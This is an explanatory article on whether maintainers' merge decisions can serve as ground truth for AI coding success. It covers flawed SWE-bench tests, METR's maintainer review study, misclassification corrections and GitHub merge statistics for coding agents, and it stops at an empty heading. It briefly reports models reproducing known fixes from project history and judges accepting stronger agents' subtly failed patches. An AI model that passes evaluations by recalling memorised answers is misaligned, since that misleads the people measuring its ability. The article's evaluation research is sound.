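# Using real-world acceptance decisions as ground truth for AI task success

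## What an acceptance decision is and how it can err

An acceptance decision is a gatekeeper's yes or no to a finished piece of work. The gatekeeper is whoever has the power to use, publish or pay for the work, such as a maintainer who merges code into a software project, a client who signs off on a design, or an editor who accepts a paper.

Most measurements of AI systems don't involve a gatekeeper. Researchers run an automated check, a program that scores the work without human involvement, and report the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass. These checks are cheap and quick, but sometimes wrong. Some researchers treat a gatekeeper's decision as ground truth, the answer against which they mark other measurements right or wrong, but gatekeepers make mistakes too. Software is a good place to start, because the same piece of work often gets both an automated check and a gatekeeper's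 decision.

### One bug, from report to merge

Django is a Python toolkit for building websites, and part of its code checks that a new username contains only permitted characters. Robert Grosse reported a flaw in that check in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's public bug tracker. The code compared each name with a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break. A name with an invisible line break at the end therefore passed the check. The project accepted the ticket as a real bug, Ryan Schave took it on, and the project later closed it as fixed. The fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

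A pull request (PR) comes between the report and the fix. It is a proposed change to the code that other people can read line by line before it is merged. On GitHub, which hosts the code for Django and many other projects, a reviewer can comment, approve the change or request further work, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Anyone who can read the project can review a PR, but only maintainers can merge it, and a project's administrators can block any merge that lacks approvals.

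A project's automated tests usually check a PR as well. Each test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the username bug, an obvious test gives the validator a name that ends in a line break and passes only if the validator rejects it. The maintainer can look at the test results but also reads the code, and may reject a PR that passes every test if the code is hard to follow or nobody wants to maintain it for years.

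### How SWE-bench scores a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned this routine into a benchmark for language models. It collected about 90,000 PRs from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. It ran those tests before and after applying the human fix, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, including Django's username bug. Each task's reference work is the human fix that the project merged, which many researchers call the gold patch.

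A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses a scoring service that applies the model's patch and the tests from the original PR to the old code. Two groups of tests then run. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

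In SWE-bench, the acceptance decision applies to the human patch, which a maintainer merged. No maintainer has looked at the model's patch, and the score records only whether that patch behaves as the human one did in the cases the tests cover.

Many of the tests soon proved unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

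One of the flawed tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether something was missing. The test from the original PR passes only if the function issues a warning, with exact wording, that the setting is out of date. The contributors agreed on that wording in the PR discussion, which the model isn't given, so several sensible fixes would fail the test.

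### Why automated checks err in both directions

Developers write the tests in a PR to confirm one particular change, and they know the function names and messages in the finished code. The tests weren't designed to judge every possible solution, so a benchmark that uses them that way can both reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones.

Strictness has received more attention. In February 2026 OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which covers a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, each checked by at least six experienced engineers. The company's o3 model had not solved these tasks consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, all of which had passed the earlier screening. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a valid solution could do without. For example, the tests for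 one task from the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, a PR to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the task described only one of them. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

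The 59.4% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks on which its model struggled. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of the evidence behind claims that patches are correct, and note that a general estimate would need a representative sample. The 82 tasks behind the figure do set a floor of about 16% for the full 500.

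OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 with *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. In one case, the description shows a line of text with one leading space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

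Other July faults let incomplete work pass because the tests checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Reviewers seem to notice an unfair failure more easily than an undeserved pass, perhaps because a failure produces an error message.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified but should not have. They used a language model to write harder tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked systems at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed, and the leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. One example is a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. That program's settings must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original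 test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The harder tests again risked rejecting correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which their new tests had copied peculiarities of the human fix. They corrected these before reporting the main result. Even the password example is debatable, because the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention passwords in any other form. Whether a patch that ignores those other forms is faulty depends on what the project's users need, which a test alone cannot determine.

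A pass can also mislead when the patch works. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that final score came from broken tasks. Lax tests account for some of this, and models may have known some of the answers. In the February audit, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix, including the new pattern, from little more than the task's identifier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Copied code may work, but it is poor evidence that the model can fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

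### False acceptance and false rejection

Any judge, human or automated, can accept work that does not do what the task needed (a false acceptance) or reject work that does (a false rejection). The invented numbers below illustrate both errors for one judge and 100 patches.

| | Does what the task needed | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 10 (false acceptances) | 58 |
| Rejected | 12 (false rejections) | 30 | 42 |
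| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The acceptance rate here is 58%, close to the true success rate of 60%. But 22 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and the rates are close only because the ten false acceptances nearly cancel out the twelve false rejections. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't prove that the individual decisions are accurate. The ten false acceptances are 25% of the bad patches, which is the figure to use when testing the judge, but 17% of the accepted patches, which is the figure that matters to someone about to run the accepted code.

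With real patches, the columns are the hardest part to fill in. Wu and colleagues describe a study called PatchDiff, which compared how model patches and human fixes behave on SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers examined 77 model patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from that of the human fixes. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

### Agreement between judges

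Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers can at least ask whether two judges give the same one. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which they do. It flatters judges who say yes to nearly everything, since such judges will often coincide by luck. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two maintainers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each decided independently at their usual acceptance rate. Suppose two maintainers each accept 80% of patches and agree on 74%. By chance, they would both accept 64% of patches (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each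 accepted only half of the patches, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48.

Published studies often report only raw agreement. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues recount, five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118 of them (62.4%). That figure cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the developers judged a patch correct. If each had tossed a coin, they would have been unanimous about 6% of the time, but if each had said "correct" nine times in ten without looking at the patch, they would have been unanimous 59% of the time. Even a high kappa measures only consistency, because two reviewers who overlook the same kind of bug will agree and both be wrong.

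### Live, staged and written-down judgments

Researchers can use a gatekeeper's judgment in three ways. The most realistic is to collect live decisions, which gatekeepers make during their ordinary work and whose consequences they bear. For example, a maintainer who merges a bad patch will have to fix it later. But the researcher controls almost nothing. People choose which tasks to give an AI system and which results to submit, often after repairing them, and the maintainer may know who sent the work. Each decision also happens only once, so the researcher can't tell whether the same maintainer would decide the same way next month.

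A staged decision is one that a gatekeeper, or a stand-in, makes for a study, with nothing actually merged, published or bought. The researcher can choose the work, hide where it came from, include human work for comparison and give the same item to several judges. But staged decisions are less realistic. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to re-judge patches that had passed SWE-bench, the maintainers worked without their project's usual automated tools, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Decisions by stand-ins are less realistic still, as in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in which evaluators take the place of the client.

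The third way is to write down the gatekeeper's standards and build them into a grader, which may be a set of tests, a checklist, or an AI judge (a language model that scores work). Anyone can then apply the same standards to thousands of attempts, and to next year's models. However, a written standard covers only what its writers thought of, and it can turn an incidental choice into a requirement. In the scikit-learn example, contributors agreed on the wording of a warning, the wording went into a test, and years later the test was failing patches over a sentence that those contributors might gladly have changed. A maintainer can be asked about such a case, whereas a grader applies the rule as written.

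### What a yes is evidence of

Acceptance is evidence that work succeeded, and often better evidence than a passing test, because the gatekeeper can weigh things that no test covers. But acceptance depends on social and economic circumstances too. A maintainer may trust a patch from a longtime colleague but barely look at one from a stranger, and a client with a deadline may take work they would send back if they had more time. The decision also depends on what the gatekeeper can see. An editor who reads a paper without its data has to trust that the data are sound.

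Each of the following cases therefore raises the question of how much the decision, whether acceptance or refusal, depended on the quality of the work, and how much on who asked, who decided and what the decider could see. For example, a maintainer may close a sound patch for lack of time to review it, without misjudging the code. A researcher would then be wrong to record that refusal as a failure by the AI system.

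## METR: maintainers re-judge patches that passed SWE-bench

METR has studied twice whether projects would accept AI-written patches that pass their tests. In 2025 its own staff reviewed a handful of AI-written pull requests, and in 2026 it paid maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review several hundred patches. The second study gives a pass rate and an acceptance rate for the same models on the same tasks.

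### The 2025 pilot

METR took up the question after its early 2025 trial found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. This was surprising because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. One possible explanation was that tests leave out much of what a project needs from a change.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a small check of this idea on 18 issues from the same trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji with a skin tone counts as a single character. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every issue without seeing the human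 author's tests. In several runs it found the human solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those runs.

The model passed all the hidden tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its PRs, each for a different issue, and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 PRs had also failed the tests. Of the four that passed, one got the core function wrong, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The PRs that failed had testing and documentation problems about as often, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing PRs mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. These were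 rough estimates that METR's staff made by comparing each PR with the human version, without asking the original developers.

Four refusals in a row are weak evidence. If a third of such PRs were acceptable, a reviewer would still refuse all four about one time in five. METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects are mature and demand more documentation and testing than many software teams do. METR had also used a basic agent with little tuning.

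### How the March 2026 study worked

For its second study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 are close to their rates on the full benchmark.

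METR took the patches from runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and removed leftover debugging files. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 generated the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR uploaded each patch as a PR to a private copy of the project, with the code as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the PRs on GitHub in waves, and no wave contained two patches for the same issue. METR told them that some PRs came from humans, but not which ones. METR later checked whether maintainers grew stricter or more lenient as they saw the same issue repeatedly, and found no sign of either.

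For each PR, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes. A maintainer who requested changes gave a main reason, and for every PR the maintainers also estimated how far it had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR asked them to review as they would in real life, with two exceptions:

- They had no continuous integration (the project's usual automated tests and style checks), because it could not be kept running on the old code. METR told the maintainers instead that the patches had passed a set of tests.
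- They were to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. This was a real concession to the models, given that all four passing PRs in the pilot had fallen short on tests.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests (the sum of the counts for the five models) and 31 had failed. METR left the other failing patches unreviewed and assumed that maintainers would have rejected them all.

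METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audits give some reason to doubt this, because they found many SWE-bench tests that fail valid solutions. To check, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this rate barely changed METR's results. But METR had not picked the patches at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. If the tests rejected more valid patches than METR allowed for, the true acceptance rate is higher than METR's figure, and the gap between it and the SWE-bench score is smaller.

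### What the maintainers decided

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 human patches that had already been merged, a random half of the reference solutions for the 95 tasks. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, as mentioned earlier. METR treated the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. It left the pass rates unadjusted because every human patch passes the tests.

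After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its patches accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, maintainers thus accepted just under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise, but the share implied by these figures is about 42%.

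The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest may have higher standards than the other two, or METR may have happened to recruit a strict reviewer. The study had only one maintainer each for pytest and Sphinx, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. A kappa can't be calculated for scikit-learn either, because METR divided that project's patches between its two maintainers.

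Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code. The tests had wrongly accepted these patches. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to catch.

The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 failed the tests less often, and more of its patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

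To test whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR applied a looser standard. It counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test pass rates.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

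| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon based on tests is about six times as long as the one based on maintainers' decisions. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and its tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend some curves beyond the data. If the curves use unadjusted decisions, part of the difference comes from the maintainers' general strictness, since they also rejected a third of the human-written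 patches. METR considers only the large difference in level well established.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

The adjustment accounts for maintainers who reject good patches, but it is correct only if maintainers never accept bad ones.

Medical statistics has terms for the two abilities involved. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad work that the judge refuses. The observed acceptance rate depends on both:

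observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part counts good patches that the judge accepts, and the second counts bad patches that slip through. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to AI judges. If specificity is 1, the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by sensitivity, which is METR's adjustment.

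The invented table in the previous section shows why specificity matters. The judge accepted 48 of 60 good patches, a sensitivity of 0.8, and refused 30 of 40 bad ones, a specificity of 0.75. The acceptance rate was 58%. The full formula gives 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%, which is the true success rate. Dividing 58% by 0.8 ignores specificity and gives 72.5%.

METR's example works the same way. With 34% of patches accepted and a sensitivity of 0.68, the true rate is 50% if maintainers reject every bad patch. If they reject 90% of bad patches, the true rate is 0.24 / 0.58, or about 41%.

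The effect is weaker in the actual study because METR counted patches that failed the tests as refused. A maintainer could wrongly accept a patch only if it had passed, so the correction should apply only to passing patches. The table below starts from maintainers' average acceptance rate for those patches, 39.5%, and keeps sensitivity at 0.68.

| Share of bad patches that maintainers refuse | Estimated share of passing patches that are good | Gap between pass rate and corrected acceptance rate |
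|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 24 points |
| 90% | 51% | 28 points |
| 80% | 41% | 34 points |

Any false acceptances by maintainers therefore make the gap wider, and METR's adjustment is the version most favourable to the models. The maintainers' true specificity is unknown, since METR didn't give them patches that pass the tests but contain known faults. They rejected nearly all of the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which suggests they notice gross failures. A bug that the tests missed is harder to spot, especially for someone reading old code without the usual tools.

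### Whether human patches are a fair yardstick

The other number in the formula, the sensitivity of 68%, is based on only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the average gap runs from roughly 15 to 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even so, the gap is hard to explain away, because maintainers would have to reject about 60% of good AI patches for it to disappear.

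A larger sample of human patches would not be enough, because the correction depends on how often maintainers accept good AI patches. An estimate of that rate from human patches could be too high or too low. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the application at hand.

METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written patches, since the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers can also learn to spot the habits of AI-written code. If maintainers were lenient with patches they recognised or suspicious of AI-written ones, they accepted less than 68% of good AI patches, and METR's adjusted scores are too low.

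On the other hand, maintainers may have been right to refuse some of the human patches, because the issues are old and a project's standards can rise over the years. Suppose a tenth of the human patches would be wrong for the project today and maintainers refused all of them. Their sensitivity would then be 0.68 / 0.9, or about 76%, and the model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 45% instead of 50%.

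The two sets of patches also cover different tasks. METR drew the human patches at random from all 95, but the maintainers saw AI patches only for tasks where a model's patch had passed the tests. Those tasks were probably easier on the whole. If maintainers accept fixes for easy issues more readily, the human acceptance rate on those tasks would have been above 68%, and the models would look worse by comparison.

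Other researchers who use the correction face the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI judge's error rates on one kind of comparison and assumed they held for another, which it calls "plausible but untested". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a single set of error rates can serve for several models only if the judge treats them all alike.

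That condition can fail. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), AI judges of SWE-bench Verified patches wrongly accepted a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks. Nobody has shown this for maintainers. If maintainers behave similarly, their specificity falls as models improve, and a rising acceptance rate would partly reflect better-hidden mistakes.

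### Whether acceptance rates are rising

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' pass rates and adjusted acceptance rates by release date. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Together with the unadjusted figures, this implies that pass rates rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance rates by about 18.

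METR fairly calls this weak evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than the pass rate. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. When METR kept only the models that had been state of the art at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference dropped to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

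Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much bolder conclusion from the same chart, arguing that acceptance rates had not improved since early 2025. The post compared three descriptions of the data: a gentle upward slope, a single step up near the end of 2024, and a constant rate throughout. It tested each by leaving out one model, fitting the description to the other four and predicting the missing one. On the Brier score, a form of squared error where lower is better, the slope scored 0.0129, the step 0.0117 and the constant rate 0.0100. The author concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

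The scores don't support that. Their square roots give the typical error, about 11 percentage points for the slope and 10 for the constant rate. With five data points, a line depends heavily on the first and last, so removing either can skew the prediction, while an average of four points can never be very far off. A flat line can therefore score better even when the true rate is rising. The step has a different problem because the author chose it after looking at the chart.

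Readers who replied to the post also objected to the choice of models. The five differ in size and come from two companies, and GPT-5, the only one from OpenAI, lowers the later part of the chart. Some readers thought the three Sonnet models were the only fair series. On METR's maintainer-based time horizons, those three go from 2 to 6 to 8 minutes, which looks like progress, though the estimates are very uncertain.

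Another reply was that a maintainer's yes-or-no decision doesn't distinguish a rejected patch with one fault from one with four, so a model can improve a good deal before its acceptance rate rises. This seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4, whose acceptance rate was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. But METR's lower bar of 80% progress should have counted near misses, and the resulting trend was still about 10 points a year slower than the trend on the tests.

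Five models are too few to show whether acceptance was rising quickly, slowly or not at all. The evidence for the gap in level is much stronger, since the gap appears in all three projects and under both standards of success.

### METR's own limits, and the evidence since

Each model had one attempt at each task and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors normally revise and resubmit their patches after getting comments, and the human patches in the study were the final, merged versions. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the code-quality problems. METR also used a single agent set-up, whose scores tend to be lower than those AI companies report. It expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code.

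The study's most serious limit now is its age. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts conceded that ability might have jumped since then and that nobody had measured newer models with the same care. METR does not seem to have repeated the study, since its list of *Notes*, with entries up to November 16, 2026, includes only the March original.

Some later work also addresses this gap. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements that maintainers had raised during code review into tests, separate from the functional tests. Many AI patches that passed the functional tests broke these requirements. FrontierCode similarly builds maintainers' standards into a grader. Both approaches can score new models without hiring reviewers each time, but in neither does a maintainer decide whether to accept the finished patch.

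*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed newer models as part of METR's November 2026 update to its time-horizon research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation differs greatly from fixing a bug in pytest, so this result can't show whether the gap in the March study has narrowed.

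Live merge rates cover newer models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no significant rise in merge rates when developers gained access to Claude Fable 5 or moved to other higher-scoring Claude models. But before the upgrades, around 95% of the PRs in these comparisons were already being merged within a week, which left little room for a rise. In a sample of 2,019 PRs, the PR's author had also merged it in 95% of cases, so an independent maintainer rarely made the decision.

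## Merge decisions on GitHub: what raw acceptance rates show

METR had to hire maintainers, and its two studies covered only a few hundred patches. GitHub has far more merge decisions on AI-written code from live projects, and anyone can download the public ones. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 PRs written through August 1, 2025 by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. These agents are language models with tools for reading and editing a whole project. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which are user bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity.

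### Merge rates by agent

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of these 33,596 PRs, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Among PRs that got a decision, the median time to that decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) reports merge rates ranging from 82.6% for Codex to 43.0% for Copilot. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex's results. The other four agents have a combined merge rate of 51%.

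Excluding open PRs can change how agents rank. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) counts the outcomes of the 8,106 PRs that fix bugs. About 42% of Copilot's fixes and 43% of Devin's were merged, but more than a fifth of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. Among fixes that had been either merged or rejected, Copilot's merge rate is ten points higher.

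| Agent | All PRs | Merged | Bug fixes merged | Bug fixes merged, leaving out open PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 42.4% | 54.2% |

All of these figures describe agents as they were in mid-2025. OpenAI had released Codex only that May. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month, a GitHub figure that Treude and Baltes (2026) cite in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

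### Who opens the PR

An agent's PR can come from a stranger, a colleague or the person who will merge it. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, explains that Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own bot accounts, while PRs by Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor appear under the account of the developer who used the agent. That developer often belongs to the project. Among the reviewers' comments Farrag collected from December 2024 to September 2026, 38% of those on Codex PRs were on PRs opened by an owner, member or collaborator of the project, compared with 43% for Claude Code and 51% for Cursor. Farrag left out PRs with no comments from anyone except the author, so the share of insiders among all Codex PRs may be higher.

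A PR opened by a bot account doesn't necessarily come from outside the project either. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers start a Copilot PR by assigning an issue to the agent, and Devin receives tasks through a web page or Slack. Nachuma and Zibran point out that AIDev doesn't distinguish PRs that a person requested from those an agent opened on its own initiative.

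Many of these merges are therefore decisions by developers about changes they requested themselves. These are still real decisions, and nobody knows better what the changes were for. But developers are likely to merge these changes at a higher rate than maintainers would merge a stranger's work. Developers choose the tasks and can repair the code before merging it. They also wanted the change before the agent started, whereas a stranger may propose something the project doesn't want at all.

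Developers who submit under their own account can also discard a poor attempt before anyone sees it. Copilot opens its PRs itself, so its poor attempts remain visible. This could account for part of Codex's 40-point lead over Copilot, but AIDev contains only attempts that became PRs, so it can't be used to measure how much.

A fairer comparison holds the submitter constant, as Watanabe and colleagues did for Claude Code. According to Farrag's summary, projects merged PRs made with Claude Code less often than human-written PRs by the same people in the same projects.

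### How many PRs get a human review

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the 33,596 PRs, and none on 98.2% of the Codex PRs. Reviewers may still have read these changes, since they can approve a PR without commenting. But half of the decisions on Codex PRs came within an hour, which makes careful review by a second person unlikely in most cases.

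Copilot's PRs drew the most discussion and had the lowest merge rate. Codex may have written better code than Copilot, or reviewers may have scrutinised Copilot's PRs more closely.

Counting only reviewed PRs wouldn't solve the problem. Nachuma and Zibran found that PRs with at least one review had much higher odds of merging, even after controlling for the agent and the size of the change. They suggest that reviewers spend their time on PRs that already look viable. If so, a sample of reviewed PRs leaves out much of the weak work, so its merge rate is too high for a different reason.

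A recorded review may also involve no human. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

### What a closed PR means

Unmerged PRs are just as hard to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 and found that 228 (38%) had closed without meaningful human involvement, often after a long period of inactivity. They balanced the sample across the five agents, so the 38% doesn't describe the full subset, which Codex dominates. Another 142 duplicated work in other PRs. A few were never meant to be merged, such as trial runs with "DO NOT MERGE" in the title.

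Alam and colleagues looked for the main reason behind 326 closed bug fixes:

| Reason for closing | Share |
|---|---|
| Failed tests, wrong or incomplete fix, failed build or deployment | 39% |
| Another PR had solved the problem, or the problem no longer mattered | 30% |
| Inactivity, no review or an unfinished one, no stated reason | 23% |
| Maintainers refused the fix after review and revision | 5% |
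| Other | 3% |

The reasons for closure differ by agent. Failed tests account for 50 of the 91 Codex closures in the sample, whereas 27 of the 50 Devin closures came from automatic rules that shut inactive PRs. Treating every closure as a bad patch would therefore mix code quality with inactivity, in proportions that vary by agent. Patches closed for reasons other than failed tests may also have been bad, but in most of those cases nobody found out.

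Duplicate pull requests can lower an agent's merge rate even when the work succeeds. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the same bug three times, merges the best pull request and closes the other two. The agent has fixed the bug, but its merge rate is 33%.

### How task mix changes the average

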